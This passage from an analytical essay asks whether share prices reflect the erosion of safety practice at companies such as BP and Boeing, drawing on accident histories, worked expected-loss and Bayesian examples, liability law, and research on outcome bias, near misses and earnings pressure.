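### Sustainability ratings

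Some investors had hired people to watch for this kind of risk. Sustainability indexes list companies that score well on environmental, social and safety criteria, and certain funds buy only those companies. When the well blew out, BP was in the Dow Jones Sustainability Indexes, the FTSE4Good index and the Nasdaq Global Sustainability 50. It had kept or gained these places after Texas City, the Alaskan leaks, the Baker report and BP's guilty pleas.

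Dow Jones dropped BP from its sustainability indexes soon after the oil spill began, with effect from 31 May 2010, according to *BP Removed from Dow Jones Sustainability Indexes* (Tickle, 2010). It used an emergency rule for extraordinary events and cited the scale of the spill. FTSE waited for its regular September review. It told The Independent that it had never removed a company between reviews (*Climate groups call on FTSE to remove BP*).

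3BL Media's *BP's chickens are finally coming home to roost* reports that two other raters, Nasdaq and the ethical fund manager Pax World, based their decisions essentially on safety violations from before the spill. Vigeo, a European rating agency, pointed to BP's lack of progress since Texas City and Prudhoe Bay. When FTSE did act, it mentioned BP's "history of similar incidents", according to domain-b's *BP excluded from FTSE4Good ethical index*.

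Every item in that history was public before 20 April 2010. The raters could have cited it in 2009, but they did not act on it until after the accident. Their record is better evidence that specialists had the information and gave it little weight than that it was unavailable. In their defence, indexes of this kind usually compare a company with others in its industry across dozens of criteria, of which process safety is one. BP could report that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, and such figures are easy to score.

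### From the blowout to the low

Investors were slow to grasp the scale of the disaster even after it began. Laguna and Capelle-Blancard (2010), in *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?*, estimated BP's abnormal loss at about 6% over the first week or so. The largest drop came after 28 April, more than a week after the explosion, once attempts to stop the leak had failed. By then, the authorities had declared a spill of national significance, and President Obama had said BP would pay for the response and clean-up.

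By 30 April BP had lost 12% of its market value, or about $25 billion, which was less than a quarter of the eventual fall. The shares dropped 13% on 1 June, the first day of London trading after BP gave up on its attempt to plug the well with heavy drilling mud. In mid-June BP agreed to set up a $20 billion compensation fund and suspended its dividend. The London closing price reached its lowest point on 29 June, at about 303p, down 54% from about 655p on the day of the blowout.

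Eleven people had died and the rig had sunk by 22 April, so the later falls in BP's share price followed news about how much oil was escaping and who would pay, rather than the accident itself. In Laguna and Capelle-Blancard's sample of 64 earlier explosions at chemical plants and refineries, companies with bad environmental and safety records lost more market value than others. Investors could evidently find a company's record and use it after an explosion.

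BP's *CEO Succession Plan* gives the company's share price in the week before the Baker report as 532p. Just before the blowout, the shares were nearly a quarter higher. The price of oil had risen by more than half in the meantime, so the gain does not prove that investors had forgotten about safety. It does rule out a safety discount that built up over those three years and was large enough to outweigh all other influences on the price.

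### Boeing before the first crash

Boeing's case is less clear-cut, because investigators found most of the damaging evidence in private documents. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after 18 months of work, during which the committee held five hearings and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republican members called it "partisan", so its judgements about blame deserve more caution than the documents it quotes.

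| Date | Event | What investors could know | Boeing's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2009 | Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Public | No dated news to measure |
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a simulated fault in new flight-control software | Revealed by later inquiries | No reaction possible |
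| 2013 to early 2019 | Boeing spent about $43 billion buying back its own shares | Public | About $75 at the end of 2012, about $295 at the end of 2017 |
| 2016 | In an internal survey, 39% of the employees who did certification work reported undue pressure | Revealed by later inquiries | No reaction possible |
| Summer 2018 | Unfinished 737s piled up at the Renton factory, and a manager there urged Boeing to halt production | Delays public, the manager's warning revealed later | No dated news to measure |
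| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people | Crash public, cause contested | Down 6.6% to about $336 |
| November 2018 | The FAA warned of faulty sensor readings, and Boeing described the software to airlines | Public | About $347 at the end of the month |
| December 2018 | FAA staff estimated that the unrepaired fault could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime | Revealed by later inquiries | About $323 at the end of the month |
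| 1 March 2019 | No new warning | | Record close of about $441 |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people | Public | Down 11% in two trading days to about $375 |
| September 2020 | The House committee published its final report | Public | The pandemic hides any reaction |
| 28 December 2023 | The FAA said it was monitoring checks for loose bolts in the 737 MAX's rudder controls | Public | About $261 at the end of the year, up 37% since January |
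| 5 January 2024 | A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight | Public | Down 8% to about $229 on the next trading day |

The FAA has long relied openly on manufacturers' employees to check designs and sign documents for it, since it lacks the staff to do everything itself. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the FAA's oversight of this delegation in published audits in 2011 and 2015. In December 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a group of FAA enforcement cases. Outsiders could therefore tell that the checks on Boeing were weaker than they looked, but not whether this made any particular aircraft unsafe.

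Boeing advertised its share buybacks. In December 2018, seven weeks after the Lion Air crash, it raised its dividend by 20% and authorized $20 billion of further purchases. The buybacks show that Boeing had cash to spare, which makes any cost-cutting on the 737 MAX harder to excuse. Critics have since treated them as money taken from safety, but the buybacks alone do not show that engineers lacked resources.

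Outsiders could see only part of the cost and schedule pressure at Boeing. Industry observers knew that the company had launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to answer a rival Airbus model, and that it was selling airlines an aircraft their pilots could fly without expensive retraining. Few outsiders knew how far this promise constrained the design. The House committee found that Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Managers had also hung a countdown clock in a conference room to keep the programme on schedule. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Renton factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that he was hesitant about putting his own family on a Boeing aircraft. Investors read about the unfinished jets outside the factory that summer, but saw them as a delivery problem.

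The fatal flaw was in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some extreme manoeuvres. MCAS compensated by moving the tail to bring the nose down. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the aircraft was flying normally. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds in the simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

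Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Before the first crash, in October 2018, most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of the system, and investors were no more likely to know about it. The claim that outsiders could not know is therefore correct about the design itself until that crash.

### Between the two crashes

The period from 29 October 2018 to 10 March 2019 does not fit the usual pattern, in which investors are calm because nothing has happened yet. An almost new Boeing aircraft crashed on the first day, and the company's shares fell 6.6% while the S&P 500 fell 0.7%. Reports of new American tariffs on Chinese goods probably caused part of the fall, since they came out that afternoon and Boeing sold many aircraft to China.

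The shares then recovered. On 1 March they closed at about $441, some 23% above their price before the Lion Air crash. Over the same period, the S&P 500 gained about 5%. Much of Boeing's rise came from its annual results. At the end of January the company reported its first year of revenue above $100 billion, and the shares jumped 6% in a day.

Investors had a fair amount of information about the crash by then. On 7 November the FAA warned in an emergency directive that a faulty sensor could make the aircraft push its own nose down. A few days later Boeing described MCAS in a message to airlines, and pilots' unions complained publicly that the company had never told them about it. Journalists reported that Boeing was preparing a software change. A sceptical investor could have concluded from these facts that the aircraft had a design problem that Boeing had kept from its customers.

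But an outsider could plausibly blame the crash on poor maintenance and a crew that failed to follow a standard procedure, which would mean that the danger lay mostly with one airline. A preliminary report by Indonesian investigators, published at the end of November, showed that the same aircraft had malfunctioned on earlier flights and that Lion Air's mechanics had not fixed the fault. Another crew had met the same problem the evening before the crash and landed safely. Boeing stressed both the failed repairs and the earlier crew's safe landing.

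Investors did not have the decisive evidence. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that there could be up to 15 more fatal crashes if Boeing changed nothing, but Congress made that estimate public only a year later. The agency judged that a warning to pilots would keep the risk acceptable until the new software was ready. Since regulators let the aircraft fly despite knowing the estimate, it is hard to blame investors for holding the shares without it.

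Boeing's record share price on 1 March is weak evidence that investors ignored a known danger. They had noticed the Lion Air crash and then accepted, or hoped for, the less damaging account of it. The second crash confirmed the worse account, but that does not make the first a clear public warning.

### The second crash and the door plug

The Ethiopian Airlines crash undermined the alternative explanation, because a different airline had lost a four-month-old aircraft in much the same way, minutes after take-off in clear weather. Boeing's shares fell about 5% on Monday 11 March and another 6% on Tuesday, taking roughly $27 billion off the company's value, while the wider market rose by nearly 2%. Regulators around the world grounded the model within three days, and the United States did not lift its ban until November 2020.

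From then on Boeing resembled BP after Texas City. The House committee had described production pressure, concealment and weak oversight in detail. Boeing had paid $2.5 billion in January 2021 to settle a criminal charge of defrauding the FAA, and regulators had halted deliveries of its larger 787 for long periods because of manufacturing defects. In August 2023 the company disclosed that a supplier had drilled holes wrongly in some 737 fuselages. In the last week of that year the FAA announced the checks for loose rudder bolts.

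Eight days later, on 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 16,000 feet. Nobody died. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing because workers at Renton had opened it for a repair and closed it without refitting the bolts or recording the job. Boeing's shares fell 8% on the next trading day. They had risen by more than a third during 2023 as airlines ordered aircraft and deliveries recovered.

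The loss that followed was more gradual than sudden. The FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month. The chief executive announced in March that he would leave, a strike closed the factories in the autumn, and the company raised more than $20 billion by selling new shares. Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty to the old fraud charge, but a judge rejected the deal that December. The same judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, a few weeks after the FAA raised the production limit to 42 a month. At the start of 2026 the shares were still below their price just before the door-plug failure, though the strike and the new shares make it impossible to say how much of that was due to safety.

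### How much outsiders could have known

Outsiders could have known before the Macondo blowout that BP managed major hazards badly. The evidence was in the findings of regulators and of a panel that BP itself had appointed, and in two criminal cases, and BP repeated the essentials in filings to its shareholders. Many companies receive safety citations, but BP had received the two largest penalties in OSHA's history, which weakens the objection that its record looks alarming only in hindsight. They had no way to know, however, that the cement at Macondo was unsound or that a drilling operation with a good reputation was about to fail.

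Boeing's history up to March 2019 supports the claim better. Weak oversight and commercial pressure were at least partly public, but these general conditions had coexisted for years with an excellent flight safety record. Until the first crash, the facts that made the 737 MAX dangerous were as well hidden as the problems with Thiokol's O-rings, and outsiders could learn only some of them before the second. In January 2024, outsiders could not have known about the four missing bolts, but by then they had strong reason to think that Boeing's factories were making mistakes of that kind.

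The public warnings showed that the company was more dangerous than it should have been, but not where or when it would fail. Investors can mark down a company's shares for a higher chance of disaster without knowing which plant or aircraft will be involved. But they still have to judge by how much, and the answer might be very little.

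## The view that markets price erosion correctly as a small risk

By the end of 2009, an investor who had read and believed every public warning about BP could still have had good reason to value its shares only a few percent lower. A sensible investor deducts the cost of a disaster multiplied by its probability, and a disaster is unlikely in any one year even at a badly run company.

### A worked example

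A hypothetical company is worth $180 billion, about what BP was worth in early 2010. A major accident would cost its shareholders $60 billion. While the company looks after its plants properly, the chance of such an accident is 0.2% a year. It then cuts inspections, leaves posts empty and puts off repairs until the chance reaches 1% a year.

1. The yearly chance has risen by 0.8 percentage points.
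2. The added expected loss is 0.8% × $60 billion, or $480 million a year.
3. Over ten years, without discounting, that comes to $4.8 billion.
4. As a share of the company's value, it is 2.7%.

The company has become five times as dangerous, yet fully informed investors should mark its shares down by only 2.7%. If they learn of the change in twenty small steps, each step should lower the share price by about 0.13%. The accident then reduces the company's value by a third, about 250 times the fall from any one step.

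Different assumptions about time change the estimate little. Discounting future losses at 8% a year cuts it from $4.8 billion to about $3.2 billion. If the extra risk lasts forever, the discounted figure is $6 billion, or 3.3% of the company's value. These figures also leave out whatever the company saves by neglecting its plants, and those savings would raise the share price.

A single step of 0.13% would be indistinguishable from noise. A share with daily noise of 2% moves about fifteen times as much on an ordinary day, and a researcher would need about 1,800 such steps to have an 80% chance of detecting their average effect. Even open criticism has modest effects. *ESG Reputation Risk Matters* (2023) examined environmental, social and governance controversies on social media involving S&P 100 companies between 2016 and 2022, and found that shares fell by an average of 0.29% on the day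 of the event.

If the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, the company has a 90% chance of avoiding it for ten years, so most investors who hold the shares will never see the loss. Calling the earlier price wrong merely because the accident happened would be outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known when it was made.

The example works because its probabilities are low. The table keeps everything else the same and varies the yearly chance after the erosion.

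| Yearly chance after erosion | Added expected loss per year | Over ten years | Share of company value | Each of twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.18 billion | $1.8 billion | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | $0.48 billion | $4.8 billion | 2.7% | 0.13% |
| 2% | $1.08 billion | $10.8 billion | 6.0% | 0.30% |
| 5% | $2.88 billion | $28.8 billion | 16.0% | 0.80% |

If the chance of an accident were 5% a year, correct pricing would noticeably lower the share price. The last row somewhat overstates the discount, because simple addition allows for several accidents in ten years, but investors should still take well over a tenth off the price. Anyone who says the market priced BP correctly must therefore believe the real chance was closer to 1% than to 5%.

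BP's history is not enough to establish whether its risk of a major accident was small or large. One accident on the scale of Macondo in ten years is statistically compatible with a yearly chance anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Even that range does not correct for the fact that people study BP because it had the accident.

### What an accident reveals

In the example so far, investors know how far safety practice has slipped. Usually they are unsure, and an accident is evidence that it has slipped further than they thought. When one happens, they should lower the price both for the damage and because the company is probably more dangerous than they had believed.

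Suppose investors think there is a 20% chance that the company's safety practice has eroded, in which case its yearly accident risk is 1%, and an 80% chance that it is sound, in which case the risk is 0.2%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the following.

1. Before the accident, the yearly risk as investors see it is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.36%.
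2. After the accident, the probability that safety practice had eroded is (0.2 × 1%) ÷ 0.36%, or about 56%.
3. The yearly risk of another accident is now 0.56 × 1% + 0.44 × 0.2%, or about 0.64%.

The rise of 0.28 percentage points adds about $170 million a year to the expected loss. Over ten years that is $1.7 billion, or 1% of the company's original value, a small addition to the $60 billion already lost.

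The second effect is large only if investors had already thought the company might be much more dangerous. Suppose they had seen a 10% chance that the yearly risk of an accident was 5% and a 90% chance that it was 0.2%. An accident would then raise their estimate of the yearly risk from 0.7% to 3.7%. Over ten years, this would add about $18 billion to the expected loss, or a tenth of the company's value.

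In the first version, each accident multiplies the odds of erosion by five, so a second one would raise the probability from 56% to 86%. This fits what happened at Boeing, whose shares recovered from the first 737 MAX crash but not from the second. Years without an accident give investors almost no evidence about erosion, since ten of them lower its probability only from 20% to about 19%.

Simon Glossner, a finance researcher at the University of Virginia, found some evidence that companies with more past incidents go on to have more. His study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *ESG Incidents and Shareholder Value* (2021), covered over 80,000 news reports of environmental, social and governance incidents at listed American companies from 2007 to 2017. But these incidents include poor working conditions and anticompetitive practices, so the finding is not specific to industrial accidents.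 A company that has just had a disaster may also repair its plants under a regulator's supervision, and investors who expect such repairs should revise their estimate by less than the formula suggests.

### Costs that shareholders never pay

Even an accurate share price reflects only the costs the company will bear. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the value of their shares but owe nothing more. If an accident at the invented company did $400 billion of harm, its shareholders could lose at most $180 billion. The same erosion would add $3.2 billion a year to the expected harm, but no more than $1.44 billion a year to the shareholders' expected loss.

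The law can lower the limit on what a company must pay for an accident. When the Macondo well blew out in 2010, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made the operator of an offshore well liable for all the costs of removing the oil, but capped its liability for economic and natural-resource damages at $75 million per incident. The Congressional Research Service (2010) explained that the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund could pay damages above the cap. The fund could pay at most $1 billion per incident and drew on a tax of eight cents a barrel, according to Holland & Knight's *Partner Vincent Foley Provides Congressional Testimony on Oil Pollution Liability* (2010). The tax meant that careful oil companies helped to pay for damage that careless ones caused.

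Suppose a spill costs $10 billion to clean up and does $20 billion of other damage. Under the cap, the company pays $10.075 billion, about a third of the total. The fund pays up to $1 billion, and the people harmed bear the remaining $19 billion or so unless another law lets them recover it.

However, the cap gave companies less protection than it appears to. The U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters* removes it if gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety regulation caused the spill. A company that has let its safety practice erode is more likely to have broken such a regulation, so it could not count on the cap. BP put its total costs at about $41 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*, though that figure includes clean-up and possible penalties under another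 law, neither of which the cap limited. An investor who assumed in 2009 that the cap would hold would have greatly underestimated the possible loss.

### The judgment-proof problem

Insolvency limits what a company pays even where the law sets no cap. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to take care. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything.

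In Shavell's model, x is the cost of care and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x) × harm. A risk-neutral owner whose assets are smaller than the harm minimizes x + p(x) × assets instead, and so takes too little care.

A company with $100 million in assets might run a plant that could do $1 billion of harm. Extra inspections would cost $3 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.2%.

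| Per year | Without the inspections | With the inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of inspections | $0 | $3 million |
| Expected harm to everyone | $10 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss to shareholders | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| Total cost to society | $10 million | $5 million |
| Total cost to shareholders | $1 million | $3.2 million |

The inspections would save society $5 million a year but cost the shareholders $2.2 million, so an accurate share price would rise when the company cancelled them. Shavell adds that such a company may also run a plant that should not exist. If this plant earned $4 million a year before these costs, it would be a net loss to society even with the inspections, but its shareholders would make $3 million a year without them.

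The type of liability makes some difference. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes, and this one would choose the inspections only if its assets exceeded $375 million. Under a negligence rule, the threshold falls to $300 million because a company that has taken proper care pays nothing.

Insurance could close the gap, but the company has little reason to buy it. Without the inspections, full cover at a fair price would cost $10 million a year, while shareholders expect to lose only $1 million. Shavell (2005) therefore analyzed rules that require people in risky activities to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. Compulsory cover would work well here if the insurer could check that the inspections were done, since spending $3 million on them would cut the premium by $8 million. If the insurer couldn't check, the premium would be the same either way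 and the company would skip them. Shavell (1986) notes that insurers can verify safety equipment more easily than behavior, such as how well a utility trains its operators, and much of the erosion at BP and Boeing was in behavior.

BP could pay for Macondo, so the judgment-proof problem explains little of why its shareholders were calm before the accident. The problem matters more for small operators and for harms larger than any company's assets.

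### When the bill comes decades later

Delay can protect even a rich company. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents to reconstruct a decision at DuPont. In 1984 its executives learned that PFOA, a toxic chemical used in making Teflon, had entered local water supplies. An incinerator to limit the emissions would have cost about $19 million in 1984 dollars, including future running costs. The executives decided against it and doubled production.

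DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in settlements, health monitoring and fines, most of it from 2005 onward. Shapira and Zingales discounted those payments at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8%, which made them worth about $100 million at the time of the decision. On legal costs alone, the incinerator was worth building only if executives saw more than a 19% chance of being caught, and Shapira and Zingales doubt that they did. Their deliberately low estimate of the harm to nearby residents' health was $369 million, nearly twenty times the cost of preventing it.

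The 19% figure depends heavily on the interest rate. If executives had discounted at 5%, the same payments would have been worth about $300 million and the break-even chance would have been roughly 9%. Also, nobody can hide an explosion the way a company can hide pollution, so for accidents the comparable delay is between the cut in safety spending and the disaster.

### Why diversified investors rarely investigate

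Spreading money across many companies reduces the uncertainty about losses from accidents but not the expected loss. Suppose a fund has equal holdings in 100 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of an accident that wipes out a third of its value. In an average year one company has an accident, which costs the fund 0.33%. An investor who holds only one of these companies faces the same average loss but much larger swings. Diversified investors should therefore deduct the expected loss from the price without demanding extra compensation for the uncertainty, which is why Shapira and Zingales assume that such investors care only about expected value.

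Investors can care about a loss without paying anyone to look for it. Shareholder Forum's *Index Fund Stewardship* (2018) gives the example of a fund with $1 billion in one company. If better oversight would raise that company's value by 0.1%, the fund's investors would gain $1 million, so it would be worth spending up to that amount on their behalf. But the fund's manager decides what to spend, and Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst (2017) point out that managers bear the full cost of oversight while keeping a small fraction of the benefit. They add that some managers want business from the companies they are meant to oversee.

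Preventing the 2.7% loss at the invented company would be worth $27 million to such a fund. A manager who charges 0.1% of assets a year would earn an extra $27,000 a year in fees, less than it costs to employ one process-safety engineer.

The view that the price is correct depends on someone finding it worthwhile to correct errors, which is a problem when the errors are small. A trader who discovered the erosion could bet against the shares, but would be trying to profit from a 2.7% error in a price that ordinary noise can move by 30% in a year. Few professionals would take that bet, so errors of this size could last for a long time.

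### What would refute this view

If investors have already deducted the expected loss from share prices, shares in companies with visibly worse safety records should subsequently earn normal returns, accidents included. They would do slightly better than other shares in years without a disaster, because buyers paid less for them, and losses from occasional disasters would cancel the gain. Predictably lower returns over a long period would be evidence that the market had not priced the risk correctly.

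In the closest academic test, Glossner reports on CLS Blue Sky Blog that a portfolio of American companies with high incident rates lagged the market by about 3.5% a year, and a European one by 2.5%. Analysts had overestimated these companies' earnings, and their shares fell when new incidents or disappointing results came out. Those surprises account for about three-fifths of the gap. The gap was wider among companies with more short-term investors, which suggests that some shareholders were neglecting public information.

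That is evidence that investors do not fully price a bad record, but it is weaker evidence that they misprice accident risk. In the worked example, investors who ignored the erosion completely would overestimate their returns by only $480 million a year on $180 billion, or 0.27%. Glossner's American gap is thirteen times as large, so most of it probably comes from ordinary bad management and weak profits rather than neglected disaster risk. He also acknowledges that he cannot rule out reverse causation, in which companies cut spending on safety and the environment because they expect poor results.

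Research on pollution points the other way. Hsu, Li and Tsou (2023), in *The Pollution Premium*, compared companies with high and low toxic emissions within the same industry and found that the heavy polluters' stocks returned 4.42% a year more. They interpret this as compensation for the risk of stricter environmental policy, which investors cannot diversify away because it would hit many polluters at once. They can diversify away the risk of an explosion at one refinery, so correct pricing predicts no comparable premium for it. Both results can be true, since a steady, measured flow of emissions differs from a history of bad news.

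No academic study appears to sort companies by their process-safety records alone and follow their later returns. Investment firms have published rougher tests of worker safety. The asset manager Schroders reports in *why might worker safety be a driver of positive returns?* that companies with fewer deaths and injuries outperformed, which it attributes to investors' inattention. Advisorpedia's *The ESG Factors Investors Actually Care About* describes a similar pattern over 14 years in a worldwide share index. According to SmartCompany, the investment bank Goldman Sachs JBWere found that large Australian companies with active safety practices did better between 2004 and 2007. A study covered by the trade publication ISHN used only 17 companies, which had applied for or won a health and safety award.

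These tests are weak evidence about disasters. Injury rates mostly measure everyday hazards, which is why BP misread its own rates. Schroders also found that safer companies had generally grown revenue faster over the previous three years, so a good injury record may simply be a sign of a well-run business.

Better data on process safety would help, but might not show whether markets price erosion correctly. If the returns of a portfolio of companies with eroding safety practices differed from the market's by 5% in a typical year for unrelated reasons, a shortfall of 0.27% a year would take more than 1,300 years to reach statistical significance. Return tests could reveal that investors overlook a large danger, but if the danger is as small as in the worked example, the tests cannot distinguish correct pricing from complete neglect.

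## The view that investors discount erosion or reward it

Psychology experiments come closer than share returns to separating correct pricing from neglect, because researchers can tell people the true odds of a gamble and then see whether they judge it by the odds or by the result. These experiments suggest that people are influenced by the result even when they think they shouldn't be. If investors do the same, every year without an accident makes a company's safety cuts look wiser than they were.

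### Judging a decision by its result

In the first of five experiments, Baron and Hershey (1988, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, though the descriptions were otherwise identical.

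The same thing happened in the next three experiments.

| Participants | What they judged | Average gap between good and bad outcomes | Gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Medical decisions | 0.70 on a scale from −3 to 3 | 12% |
| 41 | A physician's decisions to operate | 4.97 on a scale from −30 to 30 | 8% |
| 40 | Gambles for money | 9.91 on a scale from −30 to 30 | 17% |
| 29 | A physician's decisions | 2.90 on a scale from −30 to 30 | 5% |
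| 25 of those 29 | The physician's future competence | 3.41 on a scale from 0 to 100 | 3% |

The gambles are closest to investing, and they produced the largest gap. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated that choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. An investor who avoids a dangerous company is in a similar position to the man who took the $200, since in most years no accident happens and the caution looks like a mistake.

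In the fifth experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate drawing cards for them both, with each red card winning them $20 each. The classmate drew first from a "mystery deck" of unknown mix, then from a deck that was half red. When the classmate won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing classmate had reasoned better, because a black card from the mystery deck was a good reason to switch, whereas the winner switched just after a red card had made that deck look promising.

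Baron and Hershey questioned eight participants after their first experiment. Seven said that outcomes should not count, but all seven had shown the bias. The experiment had only twenty participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it online with 692 and found the effect again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

These experiments gave people all the relevant facts, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from its result. Investors rarely have all the facts. Baron and Hershey accept that a result is fair evidence when an observer does not know what the decision maker knew, so a clean record should reassure investors a little. In the example from the previous section, ten years without an accident lowered the probability of erosion from 20% to about 19%, so an investor who lowered it to 5% would be showing outcome bias.

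### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The near-miss manager scored about as well as the successful one, and both scored differently from the one who failed.

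In a second set of studies, participants made decisions under risk themselves. The group that read about earlier near misses felt safer and was more likely to choose the riskier option than the group that did not.

Bayes' rule shows how wrong that reaction can be. Suppose the invented company has a dangerous gas release in 2% of years if its safety practice is sound and in 10% if it has eroded, and that one release in ten ignites. These figures give the accident risks used earlier, 0.2% and 1% a year. Investors initially put the probability of erosion at 20%, and then a release occurs but does not ignite.

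1. The chance of erosion together with a harmless release is 0.2 × 10% × 0.9, or 1.8%.
2. The chance of sound practice together with a harmless release is 0.8 × 2% × 0.9, or 1.44%.
3. The probability of erosion is now 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 1.44), or about 56%.

Investors should reach the same 56% estimate after an explosion, because in this example whether the gas ignites depends only on luck, not on maintenance. The near miss is therefore as informative about the company's safety as an explosion would have been, and an investor who counts it as a success revises the estimate in the wrong direction.

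Harmless releases should reassure people who don't know how often a release ignites. If odds of one in ten and one in a hundred seem equally likely, ten harmless releases in a row raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to about 72%. Someone at Texas City, which had several hundred leaks in a year, could have reasoned like this in good faith. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were reasoning this way, and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the odds.

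How people respond to a near miss depends largely on how it is described to them. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. According to AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, people take far fewer precautions after a near miss that seems to show good prevention. When the account stresses luck instead, they are about as careful as people who heard of no near miss.

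Companies have an obvious reason to stress good prevention. After the Lion Air crash, for example, Boeing pointed out that another crew had landed the same aircraft safely the evening before. Investors could take that landing as proof that the standard procedure worked, or as a sign that the aircraft had nearly crashed.

### Savings show up in profits, added risk does not

Even investors who don't mistake luck for safety could reward erosion, because they value companies on reported profits. Suppose the invented company saves $300 million a year by cutting inspections and maintenance, but the added accident risk costs shareholders an expected $480 million a year. Their expected net loss is $180 million a year, but the next quarterly report will show only the saving.

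If the change is permanent and investors discount at 8%, the savings are worth $3.75 billion and the added risk costs $6 billion. Investors who look only at profits will push the shares up by about 2.1%, when the shares should fall by about 1.3%. A rise would not prove that investors had ignored the risk, because fully informed investors would also push the shares up if the cut saved more than $480 million a year.

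Managers have reason to care about small changes in profit. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) cites eBay, whose shares fell 22% after it missed analysts' forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether this pressure affects workers. They matched OSHA's injury records with company accounts and looked at companies that had met or just beaten analysts' forecasts, because earlier research had found that such companies manage their earnings more often. Their article *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* reports a sample of 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, with 35,350 observations, each for one workplace in one year.

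About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably, a difference of about 12%. After Caskey and Ozel allowed for other factors, the difference ranged from 5% to 15%. Injury rates were higher where companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each employee produced more.

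Strong demand does not seem to explain this. Busy factories have both more injuries and better profits, but if that were the reason, companies that beat forecasts comfortably should have had the most injuries, and they did not. The link was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers seem to have taken more care where injuries would soon have consequences for their company.

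### Debt, cash and injuries

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) examines whether companies have more injuries when they are short of money. It uses a government survey of injuries at 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When the same workplaces were compared over time, a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's debt (about 22% of its assets) was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries serious enough to cause a missed day of work rose by 6.5%. Later debt was not associated with earlier injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

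Debt is not random, so Cohn and Wardlaw also examined three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety.

- In 2004 a tax holiday let American companies bring home foreign profits cheaply.
- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, companies with debt about to fall due lost cash that others kept.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

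Each comparison was between affected workplaces and similar unaffected ones. Injuries moved in the opposite direction to cash flow. A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow changed the injury rate by an estimated 8% to 12% of its average.

None of the three tests is strong alone. The oil test included only 150 affected workplaces, owned by 19 companies, and the two groups in the credit test were already following different trends. The agreement among the three tests is more persuasive, because any other explanation for one result would also have to produce the same pattern in the other two.

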